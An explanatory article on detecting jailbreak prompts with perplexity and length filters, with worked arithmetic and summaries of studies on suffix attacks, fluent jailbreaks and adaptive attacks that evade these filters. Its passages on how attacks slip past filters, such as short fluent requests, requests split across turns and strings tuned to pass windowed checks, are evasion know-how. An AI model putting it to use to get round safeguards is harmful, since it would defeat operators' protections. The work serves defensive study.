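# Prompt length and unnatural wording as signals for detecting jailbreak prompts

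## Jailbreak prompts, perplexity and how a filter is scored

A jailbreak prompt is an input meant to get a language model to give an answer that its developers trained it to refuse. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast amounts of internet text, some of it harmful. Developers therefore train the models further to refuse requests for things like weapon instructions. This works fairly well against blunt requests, but less well when a user disguises the request or surrounds it with other material.

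In the documentation for its jailbreak detector, OpenAI reserves the label "jailbreak" for prompts with some adversarial framing, such as obfuscated wording or an appeal to exceptional circumstances, and leaves directly harmful requests to a separate moderation tool. A failed attempt can also count as a jailbreak. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) classified prompts by intention rather than by whether they broke a particular model, reasoning that a malicious user is worth finding even after a failed attempt.

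An input filter receives the user's prompt first, and the model gets only what the filter lets through. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, class such filters as prompt-level defences because they leave the model unchanged. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, a page in the manual for its NeMo Guardrails library, describes one that a developer switches on as an "input rail". An operator need not block every prompt the filter flags. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, suggest passing suspicious prompts to other defences or using the flags to identify malicious users. The filter needs no access to the model's internals, so anyone who runs a downloaded model can add one. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, point out that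 models on private machines lack the moderation and abuse detection that commercial providers add, so the choice of filter matters more there.

Some of these filters use surface signals, which a program can measure without understanding the request. The simplest is word count, used on the assumption that an attack has to add text to the bare request. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model, so gibberish tends to score high and ordinary prose low. A third signal is unusual style, meaning wording that differs from what people normally type into a given service. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) applies this approach to medical teaching.

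### Unreadable suffixes and fluent jailbreaks

How well a surface signal detects a jailbreak prompt depends on how the attacker produced the prompt. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated search for an adversarial suffix, which is a usually unreadable string that the attacker adds to an otherwise unchanged request to make the model comply. Suffixes found using small open models also worked on commercial chatbots, though at very uneven rates. Researchers tested most early filters against GCG.

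A fluent jailbreak is a jailbreak prompt written in ordinary, readable language by a person or a model. It may set up a role-play, give the model a persona with unusual permissions, pose a hypothetical, or split one goal over several harmless-looking messages. Pratap and colleagues call these prompts "semantic" if they are in natural language with a perplexity in the range of ordinary writing, and contain no compact string of tokens whose removal would stop them working. The second condition matters more. A defence may be able to find or remove an adversarial suffix because it is separate from the rest of the prompt, but the harm in a fluent jailbreak lies in what its sentences mean.

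Whether a jailbreak prompt was written by a machine or by hand does not determine how readable it is, and the literature is inconsistent on this point. Pratap and colleagues group two automated methods, AutoDAN and PAIR, with GCG as attacks whose output looks statistically unusual, but the figure they cite for this comes from GCG strings alone. Yi and colleagues list two separate methods named AutoDAN and describe both as able to get past perplexity filters, one of them because it optimises for readability. PAIR has one language model write and revise prompts against another, which is likely to produce ordinary sentences. For a filter that measures only the surface text, prompts should be classed by readability, so those from AutoDAN and PAIR belong with the fluent jailbreaks wherever they read as normal prose.

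### Tokens and perplexity

A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, usually a word or part of a word. Jurafsky and Martin explain in *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) that a model can build any unfamiliar word from smaller known pieces, down to single letters if necessary. The model can therefore split even a string of nonsense into tokens and give each one a probability.

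At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. Perplexity summarises how well those predictions matched the tokens that actually came. For a text of n tokens,

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(token given the preceding tokens) )

where the sum runs over all n tokens and log is the natural logarithm. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, their logarithms are negative or zero, and the minus sign turns them into positive penalties that grow as the token becomes less likely. Dividing by n gives the average penalty per token. The exponential then converts that average back from logarithms to an ordinary number.

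If each word in "Close the window please" is one token, a model might give "Close" a probability of 0.1 as the first word, "the" 0.5 after "Close", "window" 0.2 after "Close the", and "please" 0.4 after "Close the window" (these probabilities are invented). The penalties are then 2.303, 0.693, 1.609 and 0.916. They add up to 5.521 and average 1.380, so the perplexity is exp(1.380), or about 3.98.

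A perplexity of 3.98 means the model predicted the text about as well as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens at each step. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy language of three colour words. If all three are equally likely at each step, every text in the language has a perplexity of 3. If the model gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two colours 0.1 each, the text "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of 1.89, because most of it is easy to predict.

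If "please" is replaced with an unrelated token to which the model gives a probability of 0.0001, the last penalty becomes 9.210, the other three stay the same, and the perplexity rises about eightfold, from 3.98 to 31.6. The same token would raise the perplexity of a longer text less, because the formula averages the penalties, so some filters also compute windowed perplexity, over short stretches of the prompt. A text has a perplexity of 1,000 when the geometric mean of its token probabilities is one in a thousand, which is very poor prediction for English prose.

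### Why thresholds do not carry over

A perplexity filter flags a prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. Perplexity depends on the model as well as the text, so thresholds from studies that used different models can't be compared to see which is strictest. Jurafsky and Martin scored the same 1.5 million words of *Wall Street Journal* text with three simple models. A model based only on how common each word is gave a perplexity of 962, one that also used the previous word gave 170, and one that used the previous two words gave 109.

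Tokenisation also makes perplexity hard to compare between models. Two models may split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, which changes both the n in the formula and the probabilities in the sum. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, which proposes a correction for this effect, treats the varying token count as the central obstacle to fair comparison. Jurafsky and Martin hold that the perplexities of two models are comparable only if the models have identical vocabularies. Even a single model can give the same text different perplexities, depending on how the text is divided for processing. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* tests one long text on a version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and reports a perplexity of 19.44 when the text is cut into separate blocks and 16.44 when the blocks overlap, which gives the model more preceding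 text to use in its predictions.

The filters differ in all these respects and in the quantity they measure. Alon and Kamfonas scored prompts with GPT-2 and found that a perplexity cut-off close to 1,000 worked best on their data. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* uses a larger version of GPT-2 and gives example settings of 1,845.65 for the perplexity of a prompt's beginning or end and 89.79 for length divided by perplexity. Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests without any jailbreak around them. They used the logarithm of perplexity, which turns 1,000 into 6.9. Pratap and colleagues tested a ratio with cut-offs between 2 and 10. These thresholds don't show which filter is the strictest, but readers can compare how many prompts of each kind a filter flagged at its own threshold, provided that the prompts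 were similar.

### Counting flags and counting harmful answers

Suppose that a filter handles 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are jailbreak prompts. The counts below are invented.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign prompts | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of jailbreak prompts that the filter flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of benign prompts that the filter flags, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are jailbreak prompts, here 80 out of 575, or about 14%. Most flagged prompts are therefore benign, even though the filter flags only 5% of benign prompts.

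The precision is low because few of the prompts are jailbreaks. If half of the 10,000 had been jailbreak prompts, the same filter, with the same detection and false positive rates, would have flagged 4,000 of them along with 250 benign prompts, for a precision of 94%. Precision measured on a test set that is half attacks is therefore a poor guide to precision on a service where attacks are rare. Alon and Kamfonas kept attacks below 1% of their pooled data, which makes high precision harder to achieve than on an evenly split test set.

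They also merged precision and recall into one figure, the F-score, and some of the published results come only in that form. The formula is

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

and the number β sets how much more recall weighs than precision. Alon and Kamfonas chose β = 2, which favours catching attacks over sparing ordinary users. The filter in the table has an F2 of 41%, against 24% with β = 1. The right weight depends, as they note, on what a wrongly refused question costs compared with a harmful answer, and on how good the model's own defences are.

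None of these measures covers the model's response. The attack success rate does, because it is the share of jailbreak attempts that get a harmful answer from the model. A jailbreak prompt that passes the filter may still be refused by the model. Suppose that, without a filter, the model would answer 30 of the 100 jailbreak prompts in the table. If 20 prompts pass the filter and the model answers six of them, the attack success rate falls from 30% to 6%. If all 20 are among the 30 that the model would answer, the rate falls only to 20%, although the detection rate is 80% in both cases. The detection rate can therefore overstate how much harm a filter prevents when the filter mostly catches prompts the model would have refused anyway.

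The attack success rate depends on the model behind a filter as well as on the filter itself. When Pratap and colleagues gave 100 fluent jailbreaks to six open models with no filter, four of the models refused every one. For those four, the attack success rate on these prompts would have been zero with either a perfect filter or one that flagged nothing. The rate also depends on how answers are judged harmful. Pratap and colleagues relied mostly on an automated classifier, Llama Guard 3, and had three people check a subset of its labels. They warn that existing evaluation methods tend to overstate how well jailbreaks work.

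Jain and colleagues set their threshold so that no prompt in AdvBench would trigger it. By design, then, a harmful request in plain English passes the filter. The model's safety training, or another check that considers what the request means, has to stop it.

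## Why length and perplexity separate some prompts and not others

A perplexity filter can miss an adversarial suffix in a long prompt and flag a harmless typo in a short one, because the perplexity formula averages over all the tokens. A few improbable tokens therefore affect the score much less in a long text than in a short one. The numbers in the worked examples below are illustrative unless attributed to a named study.

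### Dilution in long prompts

Suppose the penalty per token averages 3 in ordinary prose and 9 in an adversarial suffix. A request of 30 ordinary tokens with a 20-token suffix has a total penalty of 30 × 3 + 20 × 9 = 270. That averages 5.4 over the 50 tokens, so the perplexity is exp(5.4), or about 221. The request alone would have a perplexity of exp(3), or about 20, so a threshold of 100 would flag the request only when the suffix is attached.

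If the same suffix follows 1,000 ordinary tokens, the total penalty is 3,180 over 1,020 tokens, and the average drops to 3.12. The suffix makes up only 2% of the text, so it raises the perplexity only from 20 to about 23. With a threshold of 100, the filter in this example would miss the suffix whenever more than 54 ordinary tokens came with it.

Strange text can also have low perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas's automated search started from a suffix of 20 spaced exclamation marks, and the prompts that still ended in those marks had perplexities below 18, presumably because the repetition makes the next mark easy to predict. Those prompts did not work as attacks. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) contains a similar case in Chinese. A short, meaningful sentence had a perplexity of 17.21, and adding a long run of nonsense words in front of it lowered the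 perplexity to 5.85.

### Windowed perplexity

One remedy for dilution is windowed perplexity, which measures short stretches of the prompt separately. Jain and colleagues split the text into contiguous chunks of 10 tokens and flag the prompt if any chunk's perplexity exceeds the threshold. In the example above, a chunk wholly inside the suffix has a perplexity of exp(9), or about 8,100, whether 30 or 1,000 ordinary tokens come before it.

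A chunk that is only partly inside the suffix scores much lower. With five odd tokens and five ordinary ones, the average penalty is 6 and the perplexity is about 400. A 20-token suffix always contains at least one complete 10-token chunk, wherever the cuts fall, but a 10-token suffix may be split evenly between two chunks, which then both score about 400. The same can happen to a 20-token suffix if the chunks are 20 tokens long. Jain and colleagues found that 10-token chunks worked best on average for the suffix lengths they tried, and their filter caught shorter suffixes less often.

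In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) tested windows of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens on six open models. The 20-token window consistently did worse than the best of the shorter ones. They attribute this to the benign text that the longer window averages in. The best size was one token for two models, 10 for three and 15 for the sixth.

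Checking a prompt in windows produces more false alarms on longer prompts, because every extra chunk is another chance for one. If each 10-token chunk of ordinary text independently had a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a benign prompt of 30 tokens would trigger the filter about 3% of the time and one of 1,000 tokens about 63% of the time. An operator who expects long prompts has to raise the threshold to compensate, which makes it easier for chunks at the edge of a suffix to pass, since they are partly ordinary text.

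Alshaalan and Rodrigues propose a running total instead of windows. Their detector uses a method from industrial quality control called CUSUM (cumulative sum), which updates a total W after each token t:

W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + Z(t) − k)

Here Z(t) is how far the token's score lies above a baseline, in units of normal variation, and k is an optional allowance, set to zero in the main tests. Ordinary tokens score both above and below the baseline, so the total keeps returning to zero. If suffix tokens average one unit above the baseline, a 20-token suffix adds about 20 to the total, however much ordinary text came first. The detector raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

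The score added to this total is the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The baseline comes from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that an operator places before every user's message. On LLaMA-2-7B, the detector reached an F1 score of 0.82, against 0.74 for the best window, while on Vicuna-7B the two were practically tied. Replacing entropy with the ordinary penalties on LLaMA-2-7B raised the F1 score to 0.87, so the gain there came from accumulating small deviations, not from using entropy. All the attacks in these tests were machine-generated suffixes. The method looks for a shift partway through a prompt, and a jailbreak prompt written by one person in one style throughout may not contain one.

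### Noise in short prompts

Penalties vary a good deal from token to token, even in plain prose. If they were independent and had a standard deviation of s, their average over n tokens would have a standard deviation of s/√n, so quadrupling the length would halve the spread. The table shows this effect for benign prompts whose penalties have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3.

| Tokens in the prompt | Standard deviation of the average penalty | Perplexity within two standard deviations |
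|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 1 to 403 |
| 25 | 0.6 | 6 to 67 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 11 to 37 |
| 900 | 0.1 | 16 to 25 |

The rows differ only in the length of the prompt, not the kind of writing. A threshold of 50 would rarely flag the 100-token prompts but would flag many of the four-token ones. A threshold of 400 would let nearly all the four-token prompts through, but it would also miss the 50-token suffix prompt from the first example, whose perplexity was 221. A single threshold has to be high enough to let the shortest messages through, so the filter loses most of its ability to detect jailbreaks among longer prompts.

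The independence assumption is false because successive tokens depend strongly on each other, as Alshaalan and Rodrigues note. For instance, an unfamiliar topic can make a whole run of words hard to predict. If neighbouring penalties had a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halved with each further step, the average over 100 tokens would vary about as much as the average over 33 independent ones. The square-root rule still gives the direction of the effect, but the spreads in the table should not be taken literally.

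*Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) plots perplexity against length for well-written sentences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity varied very widely among sentences shorter than 25 tokens. As sentences got longer, perplexity fell and its range narrowed.

The average penalty probably falls with length because a model has little preceding text to use at the start of a prompt. Random variation alone would not cause this fall. In *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like* (2022), simple word-sequence models had lower perplexity the more preceding text they used. A short prompt consists mostly of early tokens. If the first token has a penalty of 8 and every later token has a penalty of 3, perplexity is 70 for a four-token prompt and 21 for a 100-token prompt. Short benign prompts therefore tend to score too high,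 and their scores also vary too much.

Perplexity is an average over tokens, so it is unreliable for very short messages. Alon and Kamfonas got no valid perplexity for one-word messages such as "Yes", "continue" and "thanks", probably because their software scored only tokens that followed another token. Four-word messages do get a score, but a small change in wording can shift it a lot. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2 perplexities of 136.60 for "This film is good", 237.38 for "This film is bad" and 1,044.97 for "This film is goodd". The extra letter raised the perplexity above Alon and Kamfonas's GPT-2 cut-off of about 1,000.

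Perplexity also varies with subject matter. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's account of protecting its Gemini models from instructions hidden in material such as emails, warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. A threshold that works for one topic may produce many false alarms on another.

### Two opposite ways to use length

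Perplexity is noisy in short prompts, so it helps to measure length as well. A very high score over four tokens may only reflect a mistyped word, but a high score over 50 tokens is hard to produce by accident. In Alon and Kamfonas's data, suffix attacks were long, while many of the benign prompts with huge perplexities were very short. They trained a classifier on length and perplexity together, which in effect flags prompts that are both long and improbable. NVIDIA's check on the beginning and end of a prompt similarly examines only strings of more than 20 words.

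NVIDIA's other check works in the opposite direction, flagging a prompt if its length divided by its perplexity exceeds 89.79. The ratio is high when a text is long and easy to predict, as a role-play script of several paragraphs might be. If length means characters, a script of 2,500 characters with a perplexity of 20 scores 125, which is above the threshold. A suffix attack of 250 characters with a perplexity of 1,000 scores 0.25, far below most ordinary prompts.

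According to the manual's introduction to these checks, jailbreak attempts typically have higher perplexity. That fits suffix attacks, but higher perplexity lowers the length-to-perplexity ratio. The jailbreak prompts NVIDIA used to set the threshold had a median ratio of 47.32, against 2.40 for the other prompts, so most of these jailbreaks must have been of another kind. The ratio doesn't show whether they were longer, more fluent, or both.

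The short, fluent question "How do I get coffee stains out of a cotton shirt?" has 49 characters and, if each word and the question mark count as one token, 12 tokens. Suppose its perplexity is 40. A rule for long, improbable prompts would not flag it, because 12 tokens is short and 40 is far below 1,000. The length-to-perplexity ratio is 49/40, or about 1.2, in characters and 12/40, or 0.3, in tokens. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.jailbreak_detection.heuristics.checks*, the reference page for the code, doesn't define the unit of length, but both ratios are far below 89.79.

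Perplexity cannot fall below 1, the value for a text that the model predicts with certainty, so the ratio of length to perplexity can never exceed the length. At the default setting, a prompt of 89 units or fewer therefore cannot trigger the length-to-perplexity check, however predictable its wording and whatever it asks for.

| | Low perplexity | High perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Everyday questions and plainly worded harmful requests; neither rule fires | Single words, typos and scraps of code; a plain perplexity threshold fires, often wrongly |
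| Long | Role-play scripts, but also pasted articles and detailed instructions; the length-to-perplexity rule fires | Suffix attacks, but also long passages of unusual code; the rule for long, improbable prompts fires |

An operator could run both rules to cover both long-prompt cells in the table. Short prompts with low perplexity would still pass, and a third rule to catch them would also flag everyone who asks a simple question.

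### The argument that short, natural prompts get through

The general argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A surface filter gives the same verdict on any two prompts with the same surface measurements.
2. Ordinary traffic contains a great many short, fluent prompts.
3. A harmful request can be short and fluent.
4. So a surface filter can catch such a request only if it also flags a large share of ordinary prompts.

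The first premise follows from the definition of a surface filter. The film sentences illustrate it, since swapping "good" for "bad" reversed the meaning but changed the perplexity far less than doubling a letter did. An operator can weaken the premise by measuring more features. Two prompts that match on length and perplexity may differ in punctuation or vocabulary, and each added measurement makes an exact match rarer. But a new measurement helps only if harmful prompts differ from benign ones on it, and harmful requests in everyday words probably won't.

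Whether the second premise holds depends on the service. It is plausible for a general chatbot, where people type "thanks" and "continue" as well as full questions. But on a service where users paste contracts for review, a 12-word question about something else would stand out by its length alone, and a filter could reasonably send it for a closer look.

Total variation distance puts a number on how much the overlap costs. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of outcomes, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. A filter in effect picks out a set of surface measurements and flags every prompt that falls in it. The detection rate is the probability of that set among jailbreak prompts, and the false positive rate is its probability among benign prompts. Therefore

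detection rate − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance

for any threshold and any way of combining the measurements. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the same bound for telling machine-written text from human writing, in the form that false positives and misses must add up to at least 1 minus the distance. Nothing in the inequality depends on what the two kinds of text are.

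Suppose that a filter can only sort prompts into four types.

| | Short, fluent | Short, odd | Long, fluent | Long, odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts | 70% | 10% | 18% | 2% |
| Suffix attacks | 0% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Short, fluent jailbreaks | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For suffix attacks, the total variation distance is 0.88. A filter reaches that limit by flagging every long, oddly worded prompt, which catches 90% of the attacks but also flags 2% of benign prompts. For short, fluent jailbreaks, the distance is 0.30, and the filter that reaches it flags every short, fluent prompt. That filter catches all the jailbreaks but also flags 70% of benign prompts, so no operator would run it. If the operator can tolerate a false positive rate of only 1%, the best policy is to flag one in 70 of the short, fluent prompts at random, which catches about 1.4% of the jailbreaks. The bound at that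 rate is 31%, so the real limit can be far below the bound when false positives must be rare.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) gives a related bound on AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen benign text. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. If the total variation distance is d, AUROC can't exceed 1/2 + d − d²/2, which is about 0.6 when d = 0.1.

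Alshaalan and Rodrigues built a set of prompts that shows this effect and its limits. They sampled benign prompts so that their perplexities matched those of prompts from three attack methods designed to produce fluent text. As expected from this matching, whole-prompt perplexity had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51 on the six models. On the same prompts, the best windowed perplexity for each model had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.91. The benign and attack prompts overlapped almost completely in whole-prompt perplexity but much less in windowed perplexity, so the bound applies only to the features that a given filter uses. Overlap in length and perplexity therefore does not limit a classifier that takes account of what a request means.

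Computing time may also limit such a classifier. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that for some models an attacker can disguise harmful prompts from any filter that runs much faster than the model.

More text can also reduce the overlap. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* argues against pessimistic readings of the bound because, when two sources differ even slightly, the distance between collections of independent samples grows towards 1 as the collections get larger. An operator who judges 50 messages from one account together might therefore see a pattern that isn't visible in any single message. But messages in a conversation are far from independent, and someone who sends one short question supplies only one sample.

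### Whether a harmful request can always be short

The third premise is easy to support if it only means that people can phrase harmful requests briefly and clearly. AdvBench contains many such requests. Jain and colleagues tested a perplexity filter with its threshold set to let all of them through. The filter still flagged an average of about 6% of ordinary instructions from another dataset, AlpacaEval, and about 9% when it scored prompts in windows. So some harmless instructions were less probable than any of the harmful requests.

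A harmful request is less likely to be short if it also has to work, because a disguise such as a persona or a story adds length. Some tasks also need material that won't fit into a sentence. A request to change a long program has to include the program, and a request for a reply in the style of a particular person's letters has to include some of those letters. A length rule can detect such prompts, but benign prompts with the same needs are just as long.

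NVIDIA's medians suggest that many collected jailbreak prompts are long, but the evidence is indirect because the ratio mixes length with fluency. A collection may also contain long prompts because people copied popular templates without checking whether a shorter version would work. To find out whether jailbreak prompts need to be long, someone would have to shorten ones that work and record when they stop working.

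A user can spread a request that needs a lot of context over several turns, ending with a message of a few words. Alon and Kamfonas remark that the one-word messages in their data make little sense alone but are meaningful given the earlier conversation. A filter that scores each message separately would detect nothing unusual in the final message, and a filter that scores the whole conversation would again average over a long text.

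## Laboratory tests on machine-generated prompts

Perplexity filters have worked best against adversarial suffixes generated by an automated search that ignored the filter. Two 2023 studies showed this using the GCG attack. Later work supports their finding that unmodified suffixes are easy to detect, but contradicts the more hopeful conclusion that attackers would find it hard to adapt.

### Perplexity and length with GPT-2

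Alon and Kamfonas ran GCG for 50 hours on one graphics processor, with the open chat model Vicuna-7B as the target. They generated 20 candidate suffixes for each of 67 harmful requests, which gave 1,407 attack prompts, including those that still had the exclamation marks the search started from. They added 174,923 benign prompts and 79 jailbreak prompts that people had written for GPT-4. Two thirds of the benign prompts came from Tapir, a dataset for training models to follow instructions, and most of the rest were reading-comprehension questions, reasoning problems and programming tasks. Only 6,994, or 4%, were messages that people had typed to GPT-4, and Alon and Kamfonas list this shortage of real conversations as a limitation.

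Nearly 90% of the generated prompts had a GPT-2 perplexity above 1,000, and all except those with exclamation marks exceeded 200. Benign prompts in correct English mostly scored far lower, but some benign prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. High scores among benign prompts tended to come from single words or short phrases in a conversation, especially if they contained code, mathematics, misspellings or a language other than English.

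The two researchers then compared three rules on a separate test set. Two were plain perplexity thresholds, one at 400 and the other at 1,000, their best cut-off. The third was a classifier built with LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. Each tree sorted prompts through a series of cut-offs on perplexity and length in tokens.

They scored the rules by F2, the recall-weighted F-score, which in terms of counts is

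F2 = 5 × attacks caught / (5 × attacks caught + 4 × attacks missed + false alarms)

so one missed attack adds as much to the denominator as four false alarms.

| Rule | F2 | F2 without human-written prompts | Generated attacks caught, of 359 | Benign prompts flagged, of about 26,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% | nearly all | about 250 |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% | about 330 | about 45 |
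| Classifier using perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% | 355 | 1 |

The F2 scores and the figure of 355 come from the paper. The other counts are estimates from the formula, assuming that neither plain threshold caught any human-written prompts, which had low perplexities. Because the published scores are rounded, the number of false alarms at the threshold of 1,000 could range from about 20 to 90. Alon and Kamfonas write that every attack the classifier missed was human-written, but their table also lists four missed machine-generated attacks, and only the table's figure fits the published scores.

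With perplexity alone, lowering the threshold from 1,000 to 400 caught 20 to 30 more attacks but also raised about 200 more false alarms. Adding prompt length removed most of that trade-off, because the decision trees could apply a low perplexity threshold to prompts about as long as the attacks and a much higher one to very short prompts.

Detection was probably easier in this test than it would be in practice. Every search started from the same 20 exclamation marks, so the suffixes were likely similar in length. Each request also appeared with about 20 different suffixes, and the paper mentions no step to keep all versions of a request in the same set, whether training or test. The trees may have learned prompt lengths that occur in both sets. A prompt with a suffix at the end of a long document would have fallen outside that range of lengths, and the document would also have diluted the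 suffix's effect on perplexity.

The classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreak prompts in the test set. These prompts resembled ordinary ones in both length and perplexity. Missing them lowered the classifier's F2 score by only about five points, to 94.2%, because there were so few of them. If the test set had contained as many human-written attacks as generated ones, the same classifier would have scored about 55%.

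The researchers showed that a few suffixes worked on Vicuna-7B but did not count how many of the 1,407 prompts got a harmful answer, so none of these figures is an attack success rate.

### Near-total detection and its cost

Jain and colleagues had each model score its own input, so the filter needed no second model such as GPT-2. They tested five open chat models with six or seven billion parameters. The attack prompts ended with 20-token suffixes that GCG had produced using Vicuna and Guanaco, two of the five models. For each model and filter, they set the threshold just high enough to let every AdvBench request through. The benign prompts came from AlpacaEval.

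| Model | Attack success rate without a filter | Attacks that passed the plain filter | Attacks that passed the windowed filter | Benign prompts flagged, plain | Benign prompts flagged, windowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 0% | 0% | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 70% | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 0% | 0% | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4% | 1% | 0% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 12% | 0% | 0% | 7.6% | 7.1% |

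The filter caught nearly all the attack prompts on all five models, but it helped some models more than others. ChatGLM and MPT refused most of these prompts anyway, so for them the filter mainly stopped prompts that would have failed. On Vicuna and Guanaco, it blocked an attack that usually worked. The filter still lets the bare requests through, and Vicuna answered 5% of them and Guanaco 31%.

The false positive rate varied widely between models on the same benign instructions. One reason may be that the threshold depends on the single most improbable request in AdvBench, so one sentence to which a model assigns an unusually low probability raises the threshold and lets more benign prompts through. AdvBench is also a narrow sample of normal English, because it consists largely of short commands with similar wording. The windowed filter dropped roughly one benign query in ten on average,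 a rate that Jain and colleagues considered untenable.

### When the attacker knows the filter

In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the prompt with knowledge of the filter it must pass. Jain and colleagues tried this by making the search favour probable text as well as harmful answers, but the search could not achieve both. With a moderate preference for probable text, nearly every attack passed the plain filter and about 20% passed the windowed one, but the attacks worked only about as often as harmful requests with no suffix. With a stronger preference, they worked even less often.

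The same team also tried shorter strings at the moderate setting, since a short string gives the filter less improbable text to measure.

| Length of the added string | Attack success rate | Share that passed a 10-token windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% |
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% |

The 10-token strings were more effective and harder to detect than either the 20-token or the five-token strings. If the bare requests succeeded about 32% of the time, as the description of the 20-token strings implies, then the five-token strings also added almost nothing, and only the 10-token strings clearly worked as an attack.

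Longer strings are not always better, perhaps because the number of possible strings grows with every extra token, while the search can try only a fixed number of them. A very short string leaves the search few tokens with which to change the model's answer, so it may have to settle for odder ones. That would explain why the filter caught five-token strings more often than 10-token ones, even though any full 10-token window around a five-token string includes at least five ordinary tokens.

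An attacker needs a string that both passes the filter and gets a harmful answer, but the study measured the two separately. If they were independent, 17% of the 10-token strings would do both, compared with 9% of the five-token strings and 5% of the 20-token strings. These estimates are rough because the two are probably not independent, since the search had to trade one goal against the other.

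All three lengths refer to the string added to a request, not to the whole prompt, so the experiment does not show whether a short request in plain English works better than a long one.

Jain and colleagues took the results as a sign that text is harder to attack than images, where adaptive attacks usually break this kind of defence quickly. They limited their search to the same amount of computation as the original GCG attack, 513,000 model evaluations over two models, and warned that better search methods might change this conclusion.

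### A filter based on token pairs

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger adaptive attacks against a much simpler filter, based on an n-gram model. Such a model estimates the probability of a token from the n − 1 tokens before it, by counting how often each sequence occurs in a large body of text. This one uses pairs of tokens, counted in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, forum posts and code. If one token occurs a million times and a second token follows it 10,000 times, the second has a probability of about 1% after the first. The model adds one to every count so that a pair missing from the data gets a very small probability instead of zero.

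The filter calculates perplexity over every run of eight tokens (seven pairs) and flags the prompt if any run exceeds 38,276. This threshold lets through 99.9% of real text and the same share of a separate set of ordinary instructions. It is much higher than the thresholds for GPT-2 because the filter's model looks back only one token and so predicts text much less accurately.

Suppose each ordinary pair has a probability of one in 100 and each pair missing from the data has a probability of one in a billion. A run of seven pairs then has a perplexity of 1,000 if one pair is missing from the data, 10,000 if two are, and 100,000 if three are. The filter would allow an occasional misspelling or rare name but would flag the run with three missing pairs.

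A program can look up the counts in a table without running a neural network, and an operator can see which pairs caused an alarm. The filter also gives a prompt the same score whatever model it protects, so researchers can compare attacks on different models under one limit.

Boreiko and colleagues tested five automated attacks on ten open models, using 300 harmful requests. Without a filter, GCG had an average success rate of 28%, and a random-search attack called PRS had 89%. The filter cut both to nearly zero when the attacks weren't adapted to evade it. It had little effect on AutoDAN, BEAST and PAIR, which produce more fluent text, but those three had average success rates of only 10% to 22% even without the filter.

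When the researchers adapted the attacks to the filter, the average success rate was 82% for PRS and 24% for GCG. The filter had stopped nearly every unadapted PRS attack, but it lowered the success rate of the adapted ones by only seven percentage points. On Llama2-7b the success rate of PRS fell from 82% to 63%, but on the newer Llama3.1-8b it fell only from 97% to 96%.

The team also ran adapted PRS against filters of the two 2023 kinds, with Llama2-7b as both the target and the model that computed perplexity. On 50 requests, the success rate was 62% against both the windowed filter and the token-pair filter, compared with 90% without a filter. All the prompts made for the windowed filter also passed the whole-prompt filter. The two filters differed mainly in how much computation the attack needed. Adapting to the token-pair filter took about 1.5 times as much as the unfiltered attack,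 and adapting to the windowed filter took nearly seven times as much. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that the earlier filters had looked robust largely because breaking them took so much computation.

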